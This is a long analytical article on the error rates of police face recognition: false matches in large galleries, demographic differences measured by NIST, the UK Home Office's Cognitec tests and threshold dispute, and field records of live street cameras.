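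A higher threshold reduces false matches. To keep the chance of a false match at one in a thousand when searching a gallery of 49 million, the false match rate per comparison would have to be about one in 49 billion. A threshold that strict also rejects more true matches, especially when the probe image is poor, because poor images lower the scores of true matches.

### Where the arithmetic fails

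The formula treats the comparisons as independent, but all comparisons in a search use the same probe. Some faces and some pictures resemble many others, so false matches come in clusters, with many in one search and none in the next.

Suppose one probe in ten has an FMR of one in 100,000 and the others never produce a false match. The average FMR is still one in a million. In a gallery of 1.6 million, each probe in the first group produces an average of 16 false matches, so about 10% of searches return a false match, instead of the 80% in the table. The expected number per search is still 1.6, because averages add up whether or not the events are independent. A police force can therefore estimate how many innocent people its searches will return more safely with $N \times \text{FMR}$ than with the other formula, provided that the FMR comes from similar people and pictures.

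Searching a large database also makes a system more likely to confuse relatives. About 0.4% of births in the United States are identical twins, according to the US National Academies. Pairs of people drawn at random to measure a false match rate will hardly ever be twins. But a state's driving licence database includes most adults, so a search for one twin will often find the other.

The make-up of the gallery matters as well as its size. NIST extends the formula to a gallery with $n_j$ people from each group $j$. For a person from group $i$,

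$$\text{FPIR}_i = 1-\prod_j (1-\text{FMR}_{ij})^{n_j}$$

where $\text{FMR}_{ij}$ is the false match rate between people of those two groups. Most false matches are between people of the same sex and similar age and origin, so adding a million women to a gallery does little to a search for a man. The rates between groups are not zero, however, and NIST found appreciable numbers of false matches between males and females aged 12 to 20.

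The formula does not apply to the minority of programs that do not search face by face. Some adjust the highest scores so that FPIR stays constant as the gallery grows. NIST cites a SenseTime algorithm whose false positives grow in proportion to the gallery, as the formula predicts, and an NEC algorithm whose false positives do not.

### Why the look-alikes get better

A larger gallery produces more false matches and also makes the best wrong match more convincing. The tallest man in a city is usually taller than the tallest man in a village, even if the men are equally tall on average. In the same way, the highest of 24,000 similarity scores with strangers tends to be higher than the highest of 500. The right person's score does not change, because it depends only on two pictures of that person.

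Pangelinan, Bowyer and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in 2024, and Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues measured it again in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026). For each of eight "suspects", the 2026 study removed the suspect's own pictures from a gallery of Black men's mugshots and searched the rest for the most similar face. The average cosine similarity of the best wrong match rose from 0.181 in a gallery of 500 images to 0.249 in one of 5,000 and 0.406 in one of 24,000.

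With only eight suspects, the individual figures are rough, and the difference between the two smaller galleries could be due to chance. The increase from 500 to 24,000 is clearer. It also affected witnesses in the same experiment, who picked the look-alike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as those from the smaller ones.

A human reviewer faces the same difficulty with a candidate list. Argueta and colleagues expect that as a gallery grows, all the top candidates, not just the first, will look more like the probe. The largest gallery they tested was about 2,000 times smaller than the 49 million images in the table above.

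### Finding one person among billions

How often the software finds someone who is in the gallery is a different matter, and here large galleries do less harm. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, studied how the success of many kinds of identification, from browser settings to writing style to faces, falls as the population grows. They measure success by the correctness $\kappa$, the share of people identified correctly. In the simplest case, a database lists exact details about each person, and

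$$\kappa(n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|S_l|}$$

where $|S_l|$ is the number of people, including person $l$, who share that person's details. If four people have the same postcode, sex and date of birth, anyone who tries to pick out one of them from these details has one chance in four.

As the population grows, more people share their details and $\kappa$ falls. The speed of the fall depends on how much information the details carry on average (the entropy) and on how many rare combinations there are (the "tail complexity"). From these two numbers, the researchers derived a curve to fit to results from small populations and extend to larger ones. The theory does not strictly apply to face recognition, because two pictures of a face are never exactly the same, but the researchers still fitted the curve to published face recognition results. For machine learning methods in general,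 it predicted results on larger galleries better than the alternatives they tried.

For a version of Google's FaceNet that other researchers had tested on up to a million faces, accuracy falls very slowly as the gallery grows. The forecast is that it would correctly identify 62% of people from a single photograph in a gallery of all 7.53 billion people then alive. A program that identifies authors by their writing style did about as well as FaceNet among 100 people, but became much worse with more than a few hundred.

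The 62% is extrapolated to a population about 7,500 times larger than the one in the data. When Rocher and colleagues checked their forecasts for machine learning methods, the typical error was about 10 percentage points for a gallery ten times larger than the sample and about 23 points for one a thousand times larger. Current software is also much better than FaceNet was, so 62% is probably too low for today's leading products.

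Canmetin and colleagues, including Rocher, cite this research when they warn that accuracy could fall much further in nationwide policing and that false matches would multiply. The forecast supports the warning about accuracy, though it suggests a gradual decline for faces. It cannot show how many false matches would come from searches for people who are not in the gallery, because the model assumes that everyone the software looks for is in it. For people who are not, the expected number of false matches at a fixed threshold grows in direct proportion to the gallery's size.

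### A poor picture and a very large gallery

A larger gallery worsens results most when the probe image is poor. Pangelinan and colleagues varied gallery size and probe quality in their test of the ten models. The table gives the share of searches for enrolled men in which all ten models returned the same person.

| Probe | Gallery of 2,500 men | Gallery of 12,500 men |
|---|---|---|
| Original mugshot | 100% | 100% |
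| About 6 pixels between the eyes | 91.4% | 84.3% |
| About 5 pixels between the eyes | 46.3% | 33.2% |

Making the gallery five times larger did not reduce accuracy with good pictures, but it reduced accuracy by 13 percentage points with the worst ones, because the right man's score had fallen so low that more strangers could beat it. Within this range, picture quality mattered far more than gallery size, but police galleries can be thousands of times larger.

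The best-documented search of this kind led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft from a shop. The Michigan State Police compared a still from the shop's security camera, which their analyst described as poor, with a gallery of about 49 million licence, identity card and arrest photographs. They used two algorithms, one from around 2018 by Rank One Computing and one from 2011 by NEC, and each returned 243 candidates. Merino and colleagues report that an expired licence photograph of Williams was ninth on the Rank One list. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but was not on that list, and neither photograph was on the NEC list.

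Those absences were a warning, because when a candidate's other photographs do not also rank near the top, the person in the probe may not be in the gallery at all. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking for this. Under the rule that all programs must agree on the first face, Williams could not have been named either, since neither program put him first. But researchers have tested these safeguards on thousands of people, not tens of millions, and the agreement rule would also discard most correct results from pictures as bad as the worst in the table.

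The headline scores are least informative about a search like this one. NIST's miss rate of about 0.1% in a gallery of 12 million came from searches using good portraits of people who were in the gallery. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers people who are not in the gallery, but when no threshold is set it is 100% for every product on the market, so a police force cannot use it to choose between them.

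## How errors differ by race, sex and age

A test's overall error rate is an average over everyone in the test. With most face recognition software, the false match rate is ten or even a hundred times higher in some groups than in others. Testers call this gap a demographic differential. A police force that knows only the average cannot tell how many false matches to expect among the people it searches for.

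### One threshold, different scores

A system normally uses the same threshold for every search because, as NIST points out, it usually has no means of adjusting itself to the person in the picture. But with many programs, scores between different people run higher in some groups than in others. More of those scores reach the threshold, which gives the group a higher false match rate (FMR):

$$\text{FMR}_g = P(s \ge T \mid \text{two different people from group } g)$$

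The threshold $T$ is the same for every group $g$, but the distribution of the score $s$ is not.

Even a small shift in the scores between strangers can multiply the rate of false matches. Suppose these scores follow bell curves of equal width in two groups, and the threshold is four standard deviations above the first group's average. About one comparison between strangers in 32,000 is then a false match in the first group. If the second group's average is half a standard deviation higher, its rate is about one in 4,300, and if its average is a full standard deviation higher, the rate is about one in 740. The rate rises this fast because only the extreme end of the curve passes a strict threshold.

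NIST illustrates the effect on searches with a hypothetical gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is one in 100,000 between women, one in ten million between men, and zero between the sexes. If the police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, they can expect about 200 false matches for the women and eight for the men, although women make up a fifth of the gallery.

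### NIST's study of 189 algorithms

Public concern about bias grew after researchers found that software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph did badly on Black women. The best-known such study is Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades. Guessing sex is a different task from recognising a face, so those results could not show whether face recognition had the same problem. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested face recognition for that problem directly in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*.

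The study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, portraits of people applying for visas or immigration benefits, and pictures of travellers at the border. Apart from the border pictures, most met photographic standards. The mugshots had the person's race on record. For the other pictures, the study used country of birth in place of race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

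Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different demographic groups. False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred, while miss rates usually varied by less than a factor of three. In the application photos, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and the rates for Black and Asian Americans were also elevated. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged people.

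Some algorithms from China reversed part of this pattern. They had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. East Asian faces are therefore probably not inherently harder to tell apart. It is more likely that algorithms learn to distinguish the kinds of faces they are trained on. Grother and colleagues did not test this explanation, since they did not retrain any of the submitted algorithms. But NIST's later guidance names a lack of diverse training data as a cause, along with developers' failure to train for equal false positive rates.

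The team criticised most academic studies for comparing groups' miss rates at the same false positive rate. This method in effect gives each group its own threshold, which real systems do not do, and it hides the difference in false matches between groups.

For one-to-many searches, the study used 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database. Many algorithms had higher false positive rates for Black women, but a few showed no detectable difference between groups. One of these came from Idemia, and another, from NEC, was on many measures the most accurate NIST had tested. These algorithms were also among those whose false positive identification rate (FPIR) stays about the same as the gallery grows. A search program can, for instance, compare the top score with the other scores in the same search and discount a face that resembles many others, whereas a one-to-one program has only two pictures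 to work with.

The Security Industry Association, a US trade body, argued that NIST's study showed face recognition working far better across racial groups than the press had reported (SIA, 2020). That fairly describes the best search algorithms, but NIST found that error rates differed between demographic groups for most of the algorithms it tested. Grother and colleagues refused to average their results across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A police force usually runs one algorithm, so it needs the error rates for that algorithm.

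### Misses depend more on the camera

How a photo is taken affects misses much more than false matches. According to NIST, poor photography can raise one group's miss rate, for example when poor lighting underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, or when a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle.

In the 2019 study's mugshots, which police take with equipment standardised to work well for all races, Black people had the lowest miss rates, and Asian people and American Indians had the highest. In the hurried border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest miss rates, especially older people. Longer gaps between photographs for some groups may explain part of the mugshot result, but the team had not yet checked this.

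Age has a large effect on misses because faces change, and teenagers' faces change fastest. Grother reports results for an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in February 2024, using a gallery of 1.6 million. When the stored picture showed a young teenager and the probe was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. It was most accurate for people between 30 and 60. Some other algorithms did much better, according to Grother.

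The size of the gap also depends on where the threshold falls on the curve. If 1% of a group's mated comparisons score below the threshold, shifting the scores down by half a standard deviation raises the miss rate to about 3.4%. In the false-match example, a shift of the same size multiplied the rate by more than seven.

### Reducing the differences to one number

A buyer cannot easily compare products using dozens of error rates for each. In 2022 NIST published a draft report, Interagency Report 8429, on how to summarise these rates. Much of the report covers the advantages and limits of different statistics, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. NIST's search leaderboard now uses two of these statistics, both of which an international standard has required since 2024.

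One is the highest group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For $n$ groups with false match rates $\text{FMR}_1$ to $\text{FMR}_n$,

$$\text{MXOG} = \frac{\max_i \text{FMR}_i}{\left(\text{FMR}_1 \times \text{FMR}_2 \times \dots \times \text{FMR}_n\right)^{1/n}}$$

If three groups have rates of one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, the geometric mean is one in 1,000 and the result is 10. Equal rates would give 1. The other measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all the groups have the same rate and approaches 1 as the rates become more unequal.

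Neither number measures how common the errors are. Rates of one in a million, one in ten million and one in 100 million would also give 10. The worst group's actual rate is therefore useful, and NIST lists it for one-to-one algorithms. NIST compares good portraits of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using five age groups and five regions. Each algorithm's threshold gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000.

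| Algorithm | Submitted | FMR in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 2018 | 1.9% (1 in 53) |
| CloudWalk | 2020 | 0.7% (1 in 150) |
| Innovatrics | 2023 | 1.4% (1 in 72) |
| Cognitec | 2024 | 0.5% (1 in 200) |

The Cognitec figures come from Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and the others from Grother's slides of June 2026. The worst group for both Cognitec entries was West African women aged 65 and over. For Innovatrics it was Nigerian women over 65. At the same setting, the Innovatrics program was more than 200 times as likely to wrongly match two of these women as two Polish men between 20 and 35, for whom the rate was about one in 16,000. Grother presents the CloudWalk program as an example of the most accurate algorithm, so high overall accuracy does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups.

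In June 2024 Paravision, a US developer, compared itself with the 25 vendors that had the lowest miss rates. Paravision had the lowest false match rate in its worst-performing demographic group, and the next best vendor's was more than five times as high, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias*. The company chose the comparison, but it took the figures from NIST's table. Even vendors that rarely miss anyone evidently differ a great deal in their worst-group false match rates.

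In a separate table for searches, NIST compares 858,098 good-quality portraits of adults from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe against a gallery of border photos of about 350,000 people. Each algorithm's threshold is set so that one in 500 searches for East European women who are not in the gallery returns a false match. At that setting, one algorithm's false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, which means a false match in roughly two out of five such searches. For another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women.

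Some of the difference comes from the gallery, which has more than three times as many East Asian as East European women and so offers more chances of a false match. But in one example from NIST, the FPIR for West African women was about 19 times that for East European women, although the gallery had fewer than half as many West African women. These figures are useful for comparing algorithms, but a police force with a different gallery would get different rates.

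### Cognitec and the Police National Database

Police across Britain have used face recognition software whose error rates differ greatly between demographic groups. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, taken after arrest. Police and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software is version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan ID, from the German company Cognitec. Police use it after a crime, typically with pictures from security cameras, phones, doorbells or social media.

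The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software and published it in December 2025. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used the same 401 volunteers as the laboratory's test of Idemia's software. The Metropolitan Police had collected their pictures in 2022. The volunteers were aged 12 to 76 and came from agencies for actors and extras or, if under 18, from the police cadets. Of the volunteers, 168 described themselves as White, 111 as Black, 98 as Asian and 24 as of mixed or other ethnicity. Besides custody-style portraits, the pictures included selfies, photographs taken with an ordinary camera, and smartphone pictures like those an officer might take in the street. Volunteers could wear hats and sunglasses in most of these, but all were in focus.

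The laboratory placed the volunteers' images among roughly 180,000 real custody images of about 116,000 people, with about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and the three main ethnic groups. Differences in FPIR between those groups therefore do not arise from some having more faces in the gallery.

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 mated searches. It put the right person second in two others and could not process the last picture. By this measure it was almost perfect for every group. The 3,914 non-mated searches produced a very different result:

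| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

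At a match threshold of 0.8, about 10% of searches for Black women who were not in the gallery returned somebody else. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so a combined rate for Black people would have obscured how high it was for women. By age, the rate was 0.1% for volunteers aged 42 and over and between 2.2% and 5.2% for the younger groups.

The differences between ethnic groups at 0.8 are far too large to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. A rate of 0.04% in some 1,600 searches for White volunteers amounts to about one false positive. There were 60 Black women, and the standard error of their 9.9% is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 5% or 15%. Press reports that the software misidentified Black women almost 100 times as often as White women divide 9.9% by 0.1%, and a few more errors among the White women would have changed that ratio drastically.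 (How many people such a test needs in each group is a question for the design of evaluations.)

The ratio also depends on the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the FPIR for Black volunteers went from about four times the rate for White volunteers to well over 100 times, while the gap between the two rates shrank from 39 percentage points to about five. A critic who quotes the ratio and an official who quotes the gap can therefore draw opposite conclusions about the effect of a stricter setting.

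At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but the true positive identification rate (TPIR) fell to 91.9%. The software found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of White volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. The results for Asian volunteers are consistent with higher scores overall, which would produce both more false matches and fewer misses. The software did worse on both measures for Black volunteers than for White volunteers, so it was also worse at telling Black volunteers apart.

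### Who ends up on the candidate list

Without a threshold, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% for every group. Grother and colleagues concluded that differences between groups in the algorithm's false positives then don't matter, and that the human reviewer's response does. The National Physical Laboratory instead looked at the people on the list, because they are the ones a false match can make suspects in a search after a crime.

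The laboratory counted the top-ranked candidates in non-mated searches and weighted the searches to match arrest figures for England and Wales. The first column below shows each group's share of those arrests, and therefore of the weighted searches.

| Group | Share of searches | Share of wrong top candidates, no threshold | Share of wrong top candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
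| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

A threshold made the list less representative but much shorter. In 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, a Black woman would be the top candidate about 40 times if there were no threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, only 13% of searches returned any candidate, so this would happen about 12 times, even though Black women's share of the wrong candidates more than doubles. The laboratory also notes that who is searched for can affect the demographic balance of the list more than the algorithm does.

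The real database differs from the test gallery in size and balance. If its 19 million images follow the arrest figures, about 1% of them show Black women, a far smaller share than in the test gallery. That is still about 190,000 images, more than six times as many as in the test. With software that compares faces one by one, the same threshold would produce more false matches for Black women than the laboratory measured. The increase would be greater for White men, because the database would contain about 13 million pictures of them, so the ratio of false matches between the two groups might narrow. The test's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many false matches the police get.

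### A higher threshold, for a month

Police chiefs had known about the differentials for more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces. The council learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting too few leads.

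The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the impact of bias but also had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

These figures do not separate correct leads from false ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, whereas the number of police searches that returned results fell by three-quarters. Many of the lost leads may have been false. Security camera pictures may also score much lower than the volunteers' sharp photographs, so that the stricter setting rejected many correct matches too. Probably both are true to some extent. The forces' complaint would be much stronger if they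 had counted how many of the lost leads had turned out to be correct.

Pete Fussey, who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asked whether it becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. This software did involve such a trade-off, and whether the extra leads justified the extra false matches depends on how one weighs the harms. Up to November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

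The Home Office said that the algorithm was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", and that at the setting police use, it finds a person who is in the gallery in over 99% of searches. Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell the journalists what that setting is. In the test, the rate of finding people who were in the gallery (the TPIR) was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and rose above that only at lower thresholds. If the Home Office's figure comes from this test, police were using a threshold in the range where the differences between groups were clear.

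In its defence, the Home Office pointed out that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must check every potential match, and that police treat the results as intelligence, not evidence. The police reissued the training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. The Home Office had also bought a new algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant demographic variation, and planned operational tests for early 2026. In the laboratory's Idemia test, a range of thresholds produced no errors, so equal error rates were achievable on these pictures.

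The regulators' main complaint was that they had not known. Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told her office, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. There had been earlier signs. Home Office tests in 2022 found that an update to the software returned seven times as many correct matches but produced more false positives for women than for men.

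### New software and old contracts

Cognitec replied that the laboratory had tested an old product. The company released version 5.5 in 2020 and has since reached version 5.9, which it says is more accurate and much less biased. Biometric Update found support for this claim in NIST's table, where Cognitec's false match rate for the worst-affected group fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between 2018 and 2024. Other vendors, including IDEMIA Public Security, make similar claims.

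The reply is a good defence of the industry's best products but not of the police. The laboratory tested version 5.5 because the police were still using it five years after its release. The police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it and stopped using it only in 2025. One of the two programs behind the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit was nine years old at the time. Grother lists the use of outdated algorithms as a separate risk and advises agencies to write regular updates into their contracts. An agency that cites the latest NIST ranking to defend its searches should be able to show that it runs the latest version.

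NIST's December 2025 guide says that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make more errors for some groups than for others. It advises users to know their own algorithm and to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive identification rate (FPIR). Doing this loses few correct matches with good software, but it lost many with the Cognitec version, which is a reason to replace the software before debating the threshold.

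Even a small ratio between groups' error rates can matter when a system scans enough people. Grother describes a casino that compares 10,000 visitors a day with a list of 500 known cheats, at an FMR of one in a million. The casino can expect five false matches a day, or fifteen if all the visitors belong to a group with three times that rate. A large ratio may matter little when the rates are low enough. If the visitors' group had an FMR of one in a billion, the casino could expect one false match in 200 days, even if that rate were a hundred times another group's.

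## What live street cameras show about false alerts

Police use live face recognition on the street roughly as Grother's casino uses it at its door. Officers receive an alert when a passer-by's score against someone on the watchlist reaches the threshold. Police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces this way in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Many forces publish how many faces they scanned and how many alerts were wrong, so there is better field evidence about live use than about searches after a crime, and some of that evidence is very favourable to the technology.

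### The chance that an alert is right

An officer who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. This depends on the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the false positive identification rate (FPIR), and how many of the people walking past are on the watchlist.

Suppose $n$ people pass the camera and a share $p$ of them are listed. The system correctly flags $np \times \text{TPIR}$ of the listed people and wrongly flags $n(1-p) \times \text{FPIR}$ of the others. Dividing the right alerts by all the alerts removes $n$:

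$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{p \times \text{TPIR}}{p \times \text{TPIR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPIR}}$$

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) supplies realistic rates. Essex Police use this company's software at a threshold of 55. At that setting, the laboratory measured a TPIR of 89%. It estimated the FPIR at about one in 5,700 with 18,000 faces on the watchlist and one in 57,000 with 1,800. If 100,000 people walk past and 20 of them are listed, the formula gives:

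| Faces on the watchlist | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 50% |
| 1,800 | 17.8 | 1.8 | 91% |

With the longer list, about half of alerts are correct, even though the software wrongly flags only one passer-by in 5,700. Before an alert, the odds that a passer-by is on the list are 20 to 99,980, or about one to 5,000. An alert is strong evidence and multiplies those odds by TPIR/FPIR, which is about 5,000, but this only makes them roughly even.

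The table may make short lists look better than they are, because it assumes that 20 listed people walk past in both cases. A police force that cuts its list from 18,000 to 1,800 will normally remove some of those 20. If it cut names at random, only about two listed people would walk past, producing about 1.8 right alerts and 1.8 wrong ones, so the chance that an alert is right would again be 50%. A shorter list always means fewer wrong alerts, but it makes each alert more trustworthy only if the force keeps the people who are likely to come by. Essex Police say that for less serious offences they typically limit the list to the town where the cameras are, which should help.

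### Volunteers in a filmed crowd

The laboratory used the same 401 volunteers as in its tests of Idemia's and Cognitec's software. In July and August 2022, the volunteers mingled with the crowds at five real police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most walked past the cameras ten times, for a total of 3,988 walks. The laboratory later ran the saved video through Corsight's software. It measured TPIR with the volunteers' photographs on a watchlist alongside about 180,000 custody images, and FPIR with the volunteers' photographs removed.

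At threshold 55, the 3,988 walks produced seven false alerts, a rate of 0.17%, or about one in 570. The laboratory divided this rate by ten and by 100 to estimate the rates for the shorter lists. The seven alerts involved only three volunteers, and the published rates for each group imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. With so few people involved, the true rate could easily be twice as high, and then only a third of the alerts in the example with 18,000 faces would be right.

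The laboratory also considered whether the software was "equitable". It accepted differences between demographic groups if they were small enough to be due to chance or made no practical difference to the people affected. To judge practical difference, it used a limit of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people in most operations. The College of Policing, which writes guidance for British police, suggested this limit.

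At threshold 50, the software failed this test with a list of 18,000. The estimated false alert rate for Black women was about one in 375, and the differences between groups were too large to be due to chance. With a list of 1,800, the rate for Black women fell to about one in 3,700, so the laboratory judged the same threshold equitable for the smaller list.

The laboratory judged threshold 55 equitable with both lists, but on much weaker evidence. It acknowledges that seven false alerts among three people are too few to reveal a difference between groups. With 18,000 faces on the list, the estimated false alert rate for Black women was about one in 1,200, barely within the limit, while no White volunteer triggered a false alert. The result is compatible with equal rates, but also with the large differences seen at lower thresholds, where there were more errors to count.

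The share of listed people whom the software found varied by place and day, from 84% on Oxford Street on 7 July to 93% at Piccadilly Circus three weeks later. This variation was too large to be due to chance and slightly larger than the variation between demographic groups. Different volunteers came on different days, so differences between the volunteers, as well as between the surroundings, may explain part of it.

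Several features of the test made recognition easier. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video, whereas a wanted person's photograph may be years old. The organisers asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. All five days were bright and sunny, although some volunteers wore sunhats and sunglasses. The results therefore don't show how well the software would work in rain or on a winter evening.

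### What police forces have recorded

In the Metropolitan Police's early trials, many of the alerts were wrong. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe six trials they observed in 2018 and 2019. The system produced 42 alerts that officers could act on. Officers dismissed 16 of them because they did not believe the two images showed the same person. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four, mostly in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the system had matched eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

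Fussey and Murray point out that only eight of the 42 alerts (19%) were verifiably correct. The true share could be higher, because nobody checked the identity of the people whom officers dismissed or lost. But even if all 20 unchecked alerts had been right, a third of the 42 would have been wrong.

The Metropolitan Police's recent results are much better. POST reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true and that they led to 962 arrests. About one alert in 200 was wrong. The false positive rate of 0.0003% implies that the cameras scanned between three and four million faces. The force uses software from NEC, not Corsight, and POST says the National Physical Laboratory found a "substantial improvement" in accuracy when it tested police systems in 2023.

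Other forces have much smaller records. *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026) reports on Cambridgeshire Police's first use of live cameras. According to *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026), the force scanned 56,534 faces against lists of 579 and 577 people in two six-hour operations in May and June 2026. Officers confirmed nine of the ten alerts.

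By contrast, a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests from face recognition (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). That false match was the only alert in six months, according to *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article in the Russian newspaper Российская газета. The 18 deployments cost £320,786.

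Essex Police have recorded no false alerts since resuming live scanning in April 2026 after a pause. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the figures, which Corsight announced.

| Record | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, six trials, 2018–19 | not given | 42 | at least 14 | at least 33% |
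| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | 3–4 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Essex, April–July 2026 | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 0% |
| Peterborough, 2026 | 56,534 | 10 | at most 1 | at most 10% |
| Railway stations, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The Essex result is better than expected from the laboratory's figures. The force has published separate results for 16 of its deployments, covering 281,344 faces and lists of mostly 2,000 to 2,500 people. At the laboratory's rate, these deployments would have produced about six false alerts, but the force recorded none. The laboratory's estimate may be too high because it depends heavily on one volunteer. Essex Police also say the supplier has recalibrated the system to reject poor-quality images, which they blame for four false alerts before the pause.

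How a force decides that an alert was right also affects the count. The policies of Essex Police and Kent Police define a "true alert" as one where the two images show the same person, and a "confirmed true alert" as one where officers have approached the person and established this. Essex lists all 145 alerts from the 16 deployments as correct but records only 118 correct interventions. For most of the other 27, the force must have relied on the pictures. By the strict standard that gives 19% for the London trials, the Essex figure is 81%, which is still a large improvement.

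Even the number of faces scanned can be uncertain. Essex Police say the four earlier false alerts came from 76 deployments and more than 108,000 faces, while the campaign group Big Brother Watch says 2.5 million people were scanned before the pause. The police figure gives a false alert rate of one in 27,000, which is 23 times higher than the one in 625,000 given by the campaigners' figure. The police figure is probably a mistake, because it would mean about 1,400 faces per deployment, whereas the 16 deployments averaged about 17,600.

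### One mistake, two denominators

The British Transport Police's system wrongly flagged fewer than one passenger in 500,000, but every alert it issued was wrong. Both rates count the same mistake, the first as a share of all the faces scanned and the second as a share of all the alerts.

The rate per face is nearly always tiny, because almost everyone who passes is not on the list and does not look much like anyone on it. The share of wrong alerts depends on how many listed people come by. With Corsight's estimated rates for a list of 1,800, the formula gives:

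| Listed people per 100,000 passers-by | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|
| 200 | 99% |
| 20 | 91% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 0 | 0% |

Roughly half the alerts are wrong when the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist equals the system's false positive rate divided by its true positive rate (FPIR/TPIR), which here is about two in 100,000. The Metropolitan Police had around 60 true alerts per 100,000 faces, so they evidently put their cameras where people on their lists go. The railway police either did not place their cameras this way or missed the listed people who passed.

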